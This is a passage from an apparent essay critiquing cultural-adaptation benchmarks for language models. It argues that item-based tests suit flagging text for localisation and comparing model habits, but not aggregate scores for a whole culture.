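AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise benchmarks based on the assumption that a few annotators can represent a culture and that its members agree. They want researchers to record disagreement as data, which would be easy in item-based tests. Kabir and colleagues call differences between good adaptations cultural pluralism, but they keep only one version of each in their benchmark. Keeping every version that a native speaker accepted would have taken little extra work and made the scores fairer.

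Their other main proposal, to have social scientists help lead every stage of the work, would cost much more and would probably produce smaller benchmarks that are harder to compare. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a study of how people negotiate norms, but not for checking whether a model uses the right currency.

### Which uses survive

Items work well for finding places in a text that may need attention. A publisher preparing an American maths book for schools in Kolkata could have a model mark the likely items and then ask local teachers, who would know what *taka* means, to correct the list. The list only has to help with this book, so it doesn't have to represent Bengali culture.

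Items are also suitable for comparing models or translators on the same texts for the same readers. The publisher could count how often each model uses the same three names or moves a story to a festival. These counts would reveal habits that a reviewer reading one page at a time would miss, as long as someone who knows the language checks the labels.

A total score for "Arabic culture" or "Indian culture" is hard to defend against these objections, because it depends on which items the researchers chose and whose answers they used as the reference. Comparing such totals between cultures is even harder to defend, because one list may contain more idioms or more obscure festivals than another. A score for "invisible culture" is also hard to defend if the sentences name the values they are supposed to test. To test those values, researchers could keep the item-based format but delete the explanation,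 and ask the model why the man came ten minutes early.
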